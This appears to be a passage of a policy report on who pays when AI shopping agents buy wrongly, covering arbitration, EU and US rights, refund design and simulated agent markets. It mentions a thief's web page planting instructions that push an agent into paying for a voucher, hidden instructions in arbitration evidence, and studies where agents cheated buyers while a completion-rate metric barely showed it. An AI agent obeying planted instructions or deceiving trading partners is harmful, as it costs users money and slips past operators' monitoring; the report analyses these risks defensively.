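| **Complaint within a platform** | The platform's staff, with software | It is the company's own decision | The company judges itself |
| **Certified outside body** | Independent reviewers | No | Few people go that far |
| **Marketplace dispute system** | Mostly software | Yes, within the marketplace | Works only for a few standard complaints |
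| **Ombudsman** | Independent staff | Yes, if the consumer accepts | Expensive for small claims |
| **AI arbitration** | A model, usually with a human arbitrator | Yes, if both sides validly agreed to it | Shared errors and manipulation |

In arbitration, the two sides agree to accept a private judge's decision. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. The system drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator checks it, changes it if necessary and signs it. The argument for extending this system to shopping disputes is cost, since an hour of a lawyer's time can cost more than a flight.

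In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had used in an experiment with American federal judges. A sympathetic defendant had swayed the judges, while precedent had little effect on them. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. It is a very old model by now, so this may not hold for its successors. A judge that sticks to written terms would suit a dispute over a price limit, but it might be too rigid for the short connection in Case 1.

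An AI arbitrator that uses the same model as the shopping agent may misread the mandate in the same way. Because it reads what both sides submit, someone could also hide an instruction in the evidence, as the thief in Case 4 did on a web page. A market could reduce both risks by giving each case to two models from different developers, swapping the order of the two sides' submissions, and sending the case to a person whenever the answers differ. In the EU, an AI arbitrator could face stricter duties than the shopping agent, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes some systems for resolving disputes out of court.

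### Legal rights to an explanation and a human review

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions about a person that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

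If a shop's software refuses a customer credit, the customer can probably use this right under Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case (2023) that even producing a credit score can count as an automated decision under that article if a lender relies heavily on the score. A price may also qualify if it is high enough to shut somebody out, according to guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities. A wrong $600 ticket is a much harder case, and a company that an agent excludes has no claim under Article 22 because the GDPR protects only people.

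Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in certain decisions about them, but no right to a new decision. It covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, so it could help the customer who can't pay in instalments but not the traveller. It seems unlikely to have much effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated systems that influence important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and insurance, but it does not cover ordinary shopping. People who receive an unfavourable decision can get an explanation, correct wrong data about themselves and ask for human review.

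The proposed Digital Fairness Act would be the first EU law written for shopping agents. Article 26 would let consumers choose which purchases to confirm, according to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), by the law firm William Fry. The rule would cover both a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. Consumers could change their choice at any time, and those who gave up confirmation entirely would keep their consumer rights. If the provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen.

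An agent funded by commissions would therefore have to ask for the user's approval far more often than one funded by subscriptions. That protects against disloyal agents, although a user who gets such a request with every purchase may soon approve them all. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the law professor Christoph Busch welcomes the rules on agents as particularly important. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) adds that the provider must confirm the consumer's choice in a form the consumer can keep. The definition of an "automated system" isn't tied to the one in the AI Act, so the rules may also cover simple tools that follow fixed instructions.

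Article 26 lets consumers set conditions like the traveller's rule about non-refundable fares. If the agent in Case 2 bought such a fare without asking, the provider would arguably have broken the article. Any breach of the proposal's new digital rules would automatically be an unfair commercial practice, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Consumers could then seek the remedies for such practices, which under current EU law include compensation. So although the proposal doesn't assign the loss from agents' mistakes in general, it could support a claim in this case.

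Under the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act, the European Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some breaches that affect many countries. Article 26 leaves out financial services, and Article 27 relaxes the duty to provide information when both sides of a purchase are automated. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the act will protect consumers well where AI agents are concerned.

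Consumers may also struggle to reach a human. Freshfields, a law firm, cites a survey for the European Commission in which 44% of consumers reported trouble resolving a problem because they could reach only a chatbot, though the firm warns that the survey measured subjective impressions. Before the Commission published its proposal, Inside Privacy pointed out that EU consumers had no right to human contact that applied across all industries. The outline of new rules in the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) does not list such a right.

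Some narrower rights exist. Platforms under the Digital Services Act must offer a means of contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools. Wilson, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, reported in July 2026 that Irish shoppers would soon be able to ask for a person. But Ireland's Department of Finance is introducing that right, and it probably comes from an EU directive on financial services sold at a distance. If so, it would help a customer who wants to question a loan, but not one who disputes an airline chatbot's answer.

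### The take-up problem

An appeal can be fair, fast and free and still correct very few mistakes. Suppose agents make 100,000 purchases, of which 2,000 are wrong. If 10% of the affected users complain, there are 200 complaints, and if half of them succeed, 100 people get their money back. That is

10% × 50% = **5%** of the wrong purchases.

At Forter's average of $218 per order, users lose up to $436,000 and recover $21,800. Even a perfect judge who upheld all 200 complaints would raise the share recovered only to 10%. Users may not complain because they don't notice the mistake or decide that $30 isn't worth an evening. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) criticizes off switches for addictive features on the grounds that they leave people to protect themselves from what companies have designed. An appeal has the same weakness if it depends entirely on the user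 to start it.

When few people appeal, the provider also has little reason to be careful. In the earlier example, a strictly liable provider benefited from taking care only if at least about 44% of errors led to payment.

With automatic refunds, software compares each receipt with the mandate and offers the user a refund if they conflict, without waiting for a complaint. In Case 3, the ticket arrived one minute after the payment with conditions that read "non-refundable", so a comparison could have caught the mistake four months before the traveller did. Suppose half of the 2,000 wrong purchases break a term that software can check, and the software catches 90% of those. That produces 900 refunds. If 10% of the other 1,100 users complain and half of those complaints succeed, another 55 users get refunds, for a total of 955.

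The same software will sometimes offer a refund for a good purchase. A false alarm on 0.1% of the other 98,000 orders would mean 98 offers, worth about $21,000 if everyone accepted. The provider can reduce this cost by requiring people to return the goods or cancel the booking. No software will detect the purchases that merely turned out badly, which is a larger limitation.

EU consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, which is close to an automatic refund for many goods. The right covers a lamp that an agent chose and the user dislikes, but not a flight.

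A collective claim combines the losses of many users. A&L Goodbody, an Irish law firm, notes that class actions are increasing across the EU. If 1,200 of the 2,000 errors came from one faulty update, a consumer group would have to prove the fault only once. The number of users who get money would then depend on how it is paid out. In *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a study of American class actions, the Federal Trade Commission found a median claims rate of 9% where people had to file a claim to get paid. At that rate, 108 of the 1,200 users would get money. All 1,200 would get it if the provider had to refund their cards directly, because the provider knows who they are. Cases can take years, though, and many American companies use contracts that rule out class actions.

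Higher penalties leave the number of refunds unchanged but give the provider more reason to prevent errors. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, show that if a company pays for only some of the harm it causes, courts can restore its incentive to prevent harm by dividing the damages by the chance that it has to pay. If that chance is 5%, the award for a $218 loss is $218 / 0.05 = $4,360. Paying the full award to the user would make false claims very attractive, so the user should get $218 and the rest should go to a public fund.

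| Arrangement | Users who get redress | Share of the 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appeal | 100 | 5% |
| Appeal with a perfect judge | 200 | 10% |
| Automatic refunds plus appeal | 955 | 48% |
| Collective claim with a claim form, plus appeal | 148 | 7% |
| Collective claim with direct refunds, plus appeal | 1,240 | 62% |
| Penalty of 20 times the loss | 100 | 5% |

In the rows with a collective claim, the consumer group wins, and the usual 10% of the remaining 800 users complain. Automatic refunds are the best place to start because they are quick and raise the share just above the 44% at which taking care becomes worthwhile. An upheld appeal should also require the provider to search its logs for the same fault and refund everyone affected, so that one complaint could help thousands of users who never noticed the fault.

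### False claims and complaints from agents

False claims, like false alerts, can outnumber real ones even if only a small share of users are dishonest. If 1% of the 98,000 users with a good purchase claim that the agent got it wrong, there are 980 false claims and 200 honest ones. A reviewer who rejects 95% of the false claims still pays 49 of them. If the reviewer also approves every honest claim, about a fifth of refunds go to people who don't deserve one. The 1% is invented, and nobody has published a real figure for agent purchases.

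A clear signed mandate is the best defence against false claims, since a user can hardly say they asked for a refundable fare if the mandate doesn't mention refunds. Providers could also pay each user's first few small claims each year immediately and examine later ones more closely. Most honest users would then avoid a dispute, and dishonest users would gain little before the checks begin.

Agents can also write the complaints. With almost no effort, a user could have one review a year of purchases and appeal any that look doubtful. This could solve much of the problem of people not complaining when they have a real loss. If agents raised the complaint rate among the 2,000 people with a real loss from 10% to 80%, and half of the complaints still succeeded, 800 people would get their money back. Banning agents from filing complaints would mainly protect providers from valid claims.

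The agent that made the mistake is a poor choice to handle the appeal, because it may misread the instruction the same way again and its provider would have to pay if the appeal succeeded. Users should therefore be able to give their records to a rival provider's agent or a consumer group.

Large numbers of claims can force a company to settle whether or not they are valid. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with 5,010 couriers, as its contracts required. DoorDash faced about $9.5 million in fees before any decision on the merits. An operator with thousands of agents could put the same pressure on a small shop.

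Charging whoever files in bulk is fairer than charging individual users. Since April 2025, Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service has charged claims companies and other professional representatives £250 per case after their first ten each year. The fee falls to £75 if the customer wins. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who often file clearly baseless complaints, then stop handling their complaints for a reasonable period. A market for agents could copy both rules and accept only one claim per transaction number, from a verified user.

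When thousands of claims concern the same fault, a reviewer could examine a random sample, such as 100 from a batch of 5,000, instead of deciding each claim separately. If 90 of the 100 were valid, the provider could pay the whole batch and contest particular claims at its own expense. If only five were valid, the rest could go back to the filer, who would have to supply evidence and a deposit for each claim before further review.

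## Testing the arrangement on four failed purchases

With an appeal added, the arrangement is complete, and the four Lisbon bookings are a good way to find its weak points. In each case, assume that an American traveller booked the June trip on 1 January and paid with a Visa credit card through a registered provider. The provider's terms make users responsible for whatever the agent does. The amounts are invented.

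The design to test combines choices from the earlier sections:

1. The traveller signs structured terms that appear next to their own words. If the two differ and the screen doesn't point this out, the traveller's own words count.
2. Ordinary software checks the price, the seller and the refund conditions before payment, and the payment token works only for listed sellers.
3. The provider refunds losses from a purchase outside the mandate, up to its price, whether or not it was careless. If it doesn't answer a claim within ten days, the bank credits the traveller and collects from the provider. The provider can recover the money from whoever caused the mistake, and its deposit covers claims if it closes.
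4. The traveller bears the cost of a purchase within the mandate, unless a competent travel agent would have asked before booking it.
5. Every company keeps its part of a linked log. A provider that can't produce the mandate loses the dispute.
6. The provider must explain a failed purchase on request, even after a refund. If a complaint succeeds, it must also find and repay everyone else the fault affected.

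### From booking to refund

In Case 1, the agent buys a refundable $560 fare with forty minutes to change planes. The traveller misses the second flight on 5 June, and the airline won't rebook them for free, so they pay $250 for the next seat. Under current rules, the traveller almost certainly bears that $250. The airline sold what it described and the agent obeyed every limit, so a chargeback would probably fail. Courts rarely award negligence damages for purely financial loss. The provider may have a complete log but owes the traveller no explanation.

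Under the design, the traveller complains after returning on 12 June, and the provider has until 22 June to answer. The provider's log lists the other flights the agent rejected. If a competent travel agent would have asked about the connection first, the provider pays the $250 and has to make its agent ask about connections. The provider deserves blame only if it had reason to expect the problem, such as earlier complaints.

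The agent in Case 2 buys a non-refundable ticket for $520, and on 3 May the traveller has to cancel the trip. If the traveller had noticed the mistake on the evening of the booking, they could probably have cancelled with the airline for free. By May it is too late to get the money back, and Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for what the agent did.

The design's software check should stop this purchase, but the check fails if the agent has rewritten the refund clause as "refundable preferred" and the traveller has signed that version without being warned. The traveller's own words still count, so the provider owes $520 by 13 May. The provider is to blame if it never tested how its agent rewrites instructions, but nobody is if it tested carefully and this was a rare remaining error.

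In Case 3, the airline's agent wrongly describes a $580 fare as refundable, and the airline refuses a refund on 3 May. The airline is already responsible for its agent's answer, and the traveller can dispute the ticket as misdescribed, but it is difficult to prove what the agent said. Visa's duty to keep the order confirmation available ended on 1 May, two days before the refusal, and a confirmation need not include the conversation. If the dispute fails, the traveller can sue, but this may be slow. Jake Moffatt bought his Air Canada tickets in November 2022 and won his claim in February 2024.

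Under the design, software compares the ticket with the mandate a minute after payment, and the traveller cancels the same day. If the software misses the mistake, the provider pays $580 by 13 May and recovers it from the airline, using both companies' copies of the conversation. Both companies have something to fix, because the airline's agent gave a false answer and the traveller's agent never opened the written fare rules.

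The thief in Case 4 is clearly to blame for the $600 voucher, but probably can't be made to repay it. Under current arrangements, the traveller may get the money back if the voucher never arrives. If it does arrive, the bank may decide that the agent had permission to pay. Under the design, the payment fails because the seller isn't on the traveller's list, so no money is lost. The provider keeps a copy of the web page and reports it so that other providers can protect their agents. If the provider let its agent pay an unlisted seller, it owes the $600.

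| Case and rules | Blame | Explanation | Compensation | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1, in force** | Nobody investigates | **Empty** | **Empty**; the traveller bears $250 | **Empty** |
| **1, design** | The provider if it knew of the problem, otherwise **empty** | The provider, from its log of rejected flights | The provider pays $250 by 22 June if a competent agent would have asked | The provider makes its agent ask about connections |
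| **2, in force** | Nobody investigates | **Empty** | **Empty**; the traveller loses $520 | Visa may remove the provider, but need not |
| **2, design** | The provider if it didn't test, otherwise **empty** | The provider, from the original words and the signed terms | The provider pays $520 by 13 May | The provider fixes how its agent rewrites instructions |
| **3, in force** | The airline, if a court finds it careless | The airline, but only if someone sues | The airline owes $580, perhaps after a year or more | **Empty**, though disputes cost the airline money |
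| **3, design** | The airline if it was careless, and perhaps the provider | Both companies, from their copies of the conversation | The airline bears $580; the traveller has it by 13 May at the latest | Both companies fix their agents |
| **4, in force** | The thief, who is hard to find | **Empty** | Uncertain; the traveller may lose $600 | **Empty** |
| **4, design** | The thief, and the provider if it allowed unlisted sellers | The provider, from the saved page | No loss if the token blocks the payment, otherwise the provider pays $600 | The provider reports the page, and Visa bars the seller |

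### The two hardest cells

Deciding compensation in Case 1 is difficult because any connection looks like a bad choice once somebody has missed it. The reviewer should ask what a competent travel agent would have done on 1 January. If passengers miss this connection 30% of the time, the expected cost is 30% × $250 = $75. A competent agent would at least have offered a longer connection if it cost only $20 more. If passengers miss the connection 2% of the time, the expected cost is $5, and the booking was sensible even though it turned out badly.

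In the second situation, the traveller bears the $250. That seems right, because a human travel agent wouldn't pay for bad luck either. The weak point is the figures on missed connections, which the provider may not have or may prefer not to look for. A reviewer could then use an outside source, such as the minimum connection times that airports and airlines publish.

The other hard cell is the explanation in Case 2. If the system had relied on the language model alone to follow the refund clause, the log would show that the model bought a forbidden fare, but not why. The provider might replay the booking and find that the agent fails to follow the clause 4 times in 100, or once in 100 if the clause comes first. This would help an engineer, but it would give a traveller who asked for a reason little more than a failure rate.

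Moving the check into ordinary software makes it easier to find out which step failed and which company controls it. A forbidden fare can then get through only if the signed terms were wrong, the airline's data was missing or false, or the payment bypassed the check, and each of these leaves a different trace in the log. The traveller can therefore identify the failed step even if nobody ever learns why the model turned "nothing non-refundable without asking me" into "refundable preferred".

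### How one rule changes the effect of another

If clicking to approve a purchase always shifted the loss to the user, a provider could avoid liability by asking for approval every time. This is another reason to treat a click as approving only the facts that the screen showed clearly.

Strict liability makes refunds faster because nobody has to prove fault, but it also gives companies less reason to find out what happened. Suppose an investigation costs $2,000. It saves money if the fault would otherwise lead to ten more refunds of $520, but not if it would lead to only one. A strictly liable provider will therefore investigate common faults voluntarily and ignore rare ones, so it must still have a duty to explain what happened after it pays the refund.

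Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and advance regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Providers know more about their shopping agents than regulators do, which favours liability, but few users bring claims, which favours regulation.

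A formal model explains why it often makes sense to use both. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, published a year later as *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, starts with a firm that spends *x* on care. It then has a probability *p*(*x*) of causing harm *h*. Society wants to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*,

but a liable firm minimises

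*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the chance that it gets sued and *y* is everything it owns. If *q* is below 1 or *y* is less than the harm, the firm takes too little care. A regulator can order more care, but doesn't know how much harm each firm might do. It has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others.

For example, suppose half of all agent purchases are household goods, where a mistake costs $100, and half are trips, where a mistake costs $900. Different providers handle each kind. If a provider spends *x* dollars per purchase on care, its error rate is 1% divided by *x*. Ideally, providers would spend $1 on household goods and $3 on trips, which makes the average cost of care and mistakes $4.00 per purchase. A regulator that knows only the average loss of $500 would require every provider to spend $2.24 per purchase.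 In the next table, the chance that a provider pays is the share of users who got redress in the earlier take-up example: 5% with ordinary appeals and 48% with automatic refunds.

| Chance that the provider pays | Liability alone | Regulation alone | Both | Best standard if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9.39 | $4.47 | $4.47 | $2.24 |
| 48% | $4.27 | $4.47 | **$4.20** | $1.00 |

At 5%, liability is too weak to add anything to regulation. At 48%, the travel provider voluntarily spends $2.08, so the standard only has to address household goods and can fall to $1. Shavell shows more generally that, unless liability is very weak, using both liability and regulation is best, and the regulator can set a lower standard than it would need if it acted alone.

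A defence for firms that followed the rules would undo this. If meeting the $1 standard protected the travel provider from claims, it would cut its spending from $2.08 to $1, and the average cost would rise from $4.20 to $6.00. Most American courts avoid this problem because they treat breaking a safety statute without an excuse as negligence but don't accept obeying it as a complete defence.

There is still a case for giving compliance some weight, because courts make mistakes and the risk of unpredictable lawsuits may discourage useful new firms. A market could spare compliant providers extra penalties but still make them pay refunds.

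Shavell (2012) explains in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that negligence has a cost advantage because a court examines a firm's care only after harm has occurred, while a regulator normally checks firms whether or not they have caused harm. If 0.5% of purchases go wrong, reviewing only the failures means one review for every 200 purchases. Advance rules therefore suit requirements that software can check cheaply on every purchase, while appeals suit questions of judgment.

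Appeals can also help estimate how many bad purchases the monitoring software misses. Suppose the software finds 900 bad purchases and successful appeals reveal 200, including 150 that the software also found. The software caught 75% of the bad purchases that users found. If it caught the same share of all bad purchases, there were 900 / 0.75 = 1,200 in total. Users and the software together found 950, so about 250 remain undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because users and software tend to notice the same obvious errors.

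### What an auditor could measure

| Measure | Calculation | How a company could make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of losses compensated** | Money repaid, divided by all money lost | Count only the losses that users reported |
| **Time to redress** | Days from the complaint or automatic alert until the money arrives, for the median case and the slowest tenth | Leave out cases that are still open |
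| **Wrongful reversals** | Refunds that nobody owed, divided by all refunds | Reject every doubtful claim |
| **Incidents traced to a cause** | Incidents in which removing the suspected cause changes the result of a replay, divided by all incidents | Accept the agent's own explanation |
| **Repeat errors** | Errors from a fault after its supposed repair, per million purchases | Record an old fault under a new name |

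An auditor should calculate the first measure in money as well as in cases. If a provider repays 90 losses of $30 but none of 10 losses of $600, it has compensated 90% of users but repaid only 31% of the money lost. The auditor should also report the measures together. A company can raise the share of losses it compensates by paying every claim, but its wrongful reversals will rise too, and merchants may end up paying for them.

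Complaints can't reveal the total loss, so the auditor has to check a large random sample of purchases. If 0.5% of purchases are wrong, a sample of 2,000 will contain about ten errors, and the true rate could easily be half or nearly double the rate in the sample. With 20,000 purchases and about 100 errors, the estimate should be within roughly 20% of the truth. At $2 per check, that costs $40,000, which is a lot for a small provider but little for a card network.

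### Trying out rules before using them

In a simulated market, researchers can change one rule and keep everything else the same. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) compares six legal regimes this way in a market for data. The most relevant test for market agents so far is *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, which covers 600 short markets with GPT-5.1 agents. In each market, four sellers knew whether a buyer needed a cheap or an expensive service, but the four buyers did not. The researchers compared three arrangements: no rule, a rule that sellers could charge only for the service they provided, and a liability rule requiring sellers to solve the buyer's problem.

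Without a rule, buyers stayed away unless sellers were instructed to maximise the joint gain. The billing rule attracted buyers under only two of the four sets of seller instructions, while liability attracted all of them under every set. But even liable sellers charged for the expensive service after providing the cheap one, unless they were instructed to care about fairness or the joint gain. Liability therefore ensured that buyers got what they needed but didn't prevent overcharging. The study didn't combine liability with the billing rule, although that combination would be closest to a design with both refunds and reliable records.

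Participation alone is a poor sign that a market works. Over 16 rounds in the researchers' markets without liability, prices fell and nearly all buyers eventually took part, but sellers with no instructions to be considerate kept cheating them.

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a simulated second-hand market with 100 agents. They gave five models control of 20 of the agents for a simulated week. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of these agents' deals as sellers ended in a confirmed sale even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, this rose to 33.4%. The platform's completion rate fell only from 86% to 83%, so an operator watching that rate would hardly have noticed the increase.

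Wang and colleagues recalculated the results as if inspections always revealed such problems and buyers refused the goods. Instructions to cheat had raised average weekly earnings per agent from $20 to $33, but with these inspections the rise was only from $17.65 to $18.18. This suggests sellers should be paid only after the buyer has had a chance to inspect the item, although real inspections will miss some defects. For a flight, this would mean checking the ticket's written conditions before the airline is paid.

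A rule can also have unintended effects. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which 25 agents, running on five models, hired each other for work such as data analysis. Buyers had to pay half the agreed price and decided how much of the rest to pay after seeing the work. They underpaid for 14% of adequate work, which is similar to a wrongful reversal. Telling agents their partners' model family sharply reduced trade between families and did not bring the hoped-for improvement in quality or earnings. A market that needs this information for investigations could record it without showing it to trading partners.

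Simulated agents can't show whether a real traveller will notice a bad ticket or bother to complain. Bansal and colleagues suggest simulations in which human customers deal with agents that provide services. Tomašev and colleagues think agents for riskier industries may first need testing in a market sealed off from the ordinary economy. After that, only a limited trial with real money can show how people, banks and sellers respond.

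Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is running such trials through a scheme called AI Live Testing. According to the FCA (2026), the second group has eight firms, including Barclays and the payments company GoCardless, and the uses they are testing include payments by agents. Testing began in April 2026 and is due to finish by the end of the year, with an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so there are no results yet.

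In November the regulator also asked firms to consider what liability they might take on by accepting payments that an agent instructs, and how customers will get help when something goes wrong. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator plans a "policy sprint" on agents with firms, policymakers and technology companies. Visa runs a programme, Agentic Ready, in which banks test agent payments with live cards and real merchants.

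These trials should include purchases designed to fail. Using volunteers and refundable trial money, a bank could have an agent buy a forbidden fare, rely on a false promise of a refund, or try to pay an unlisted seller. The bank could then record how many volunteers noticed, how many complained, and how many days passed before they got their money back.
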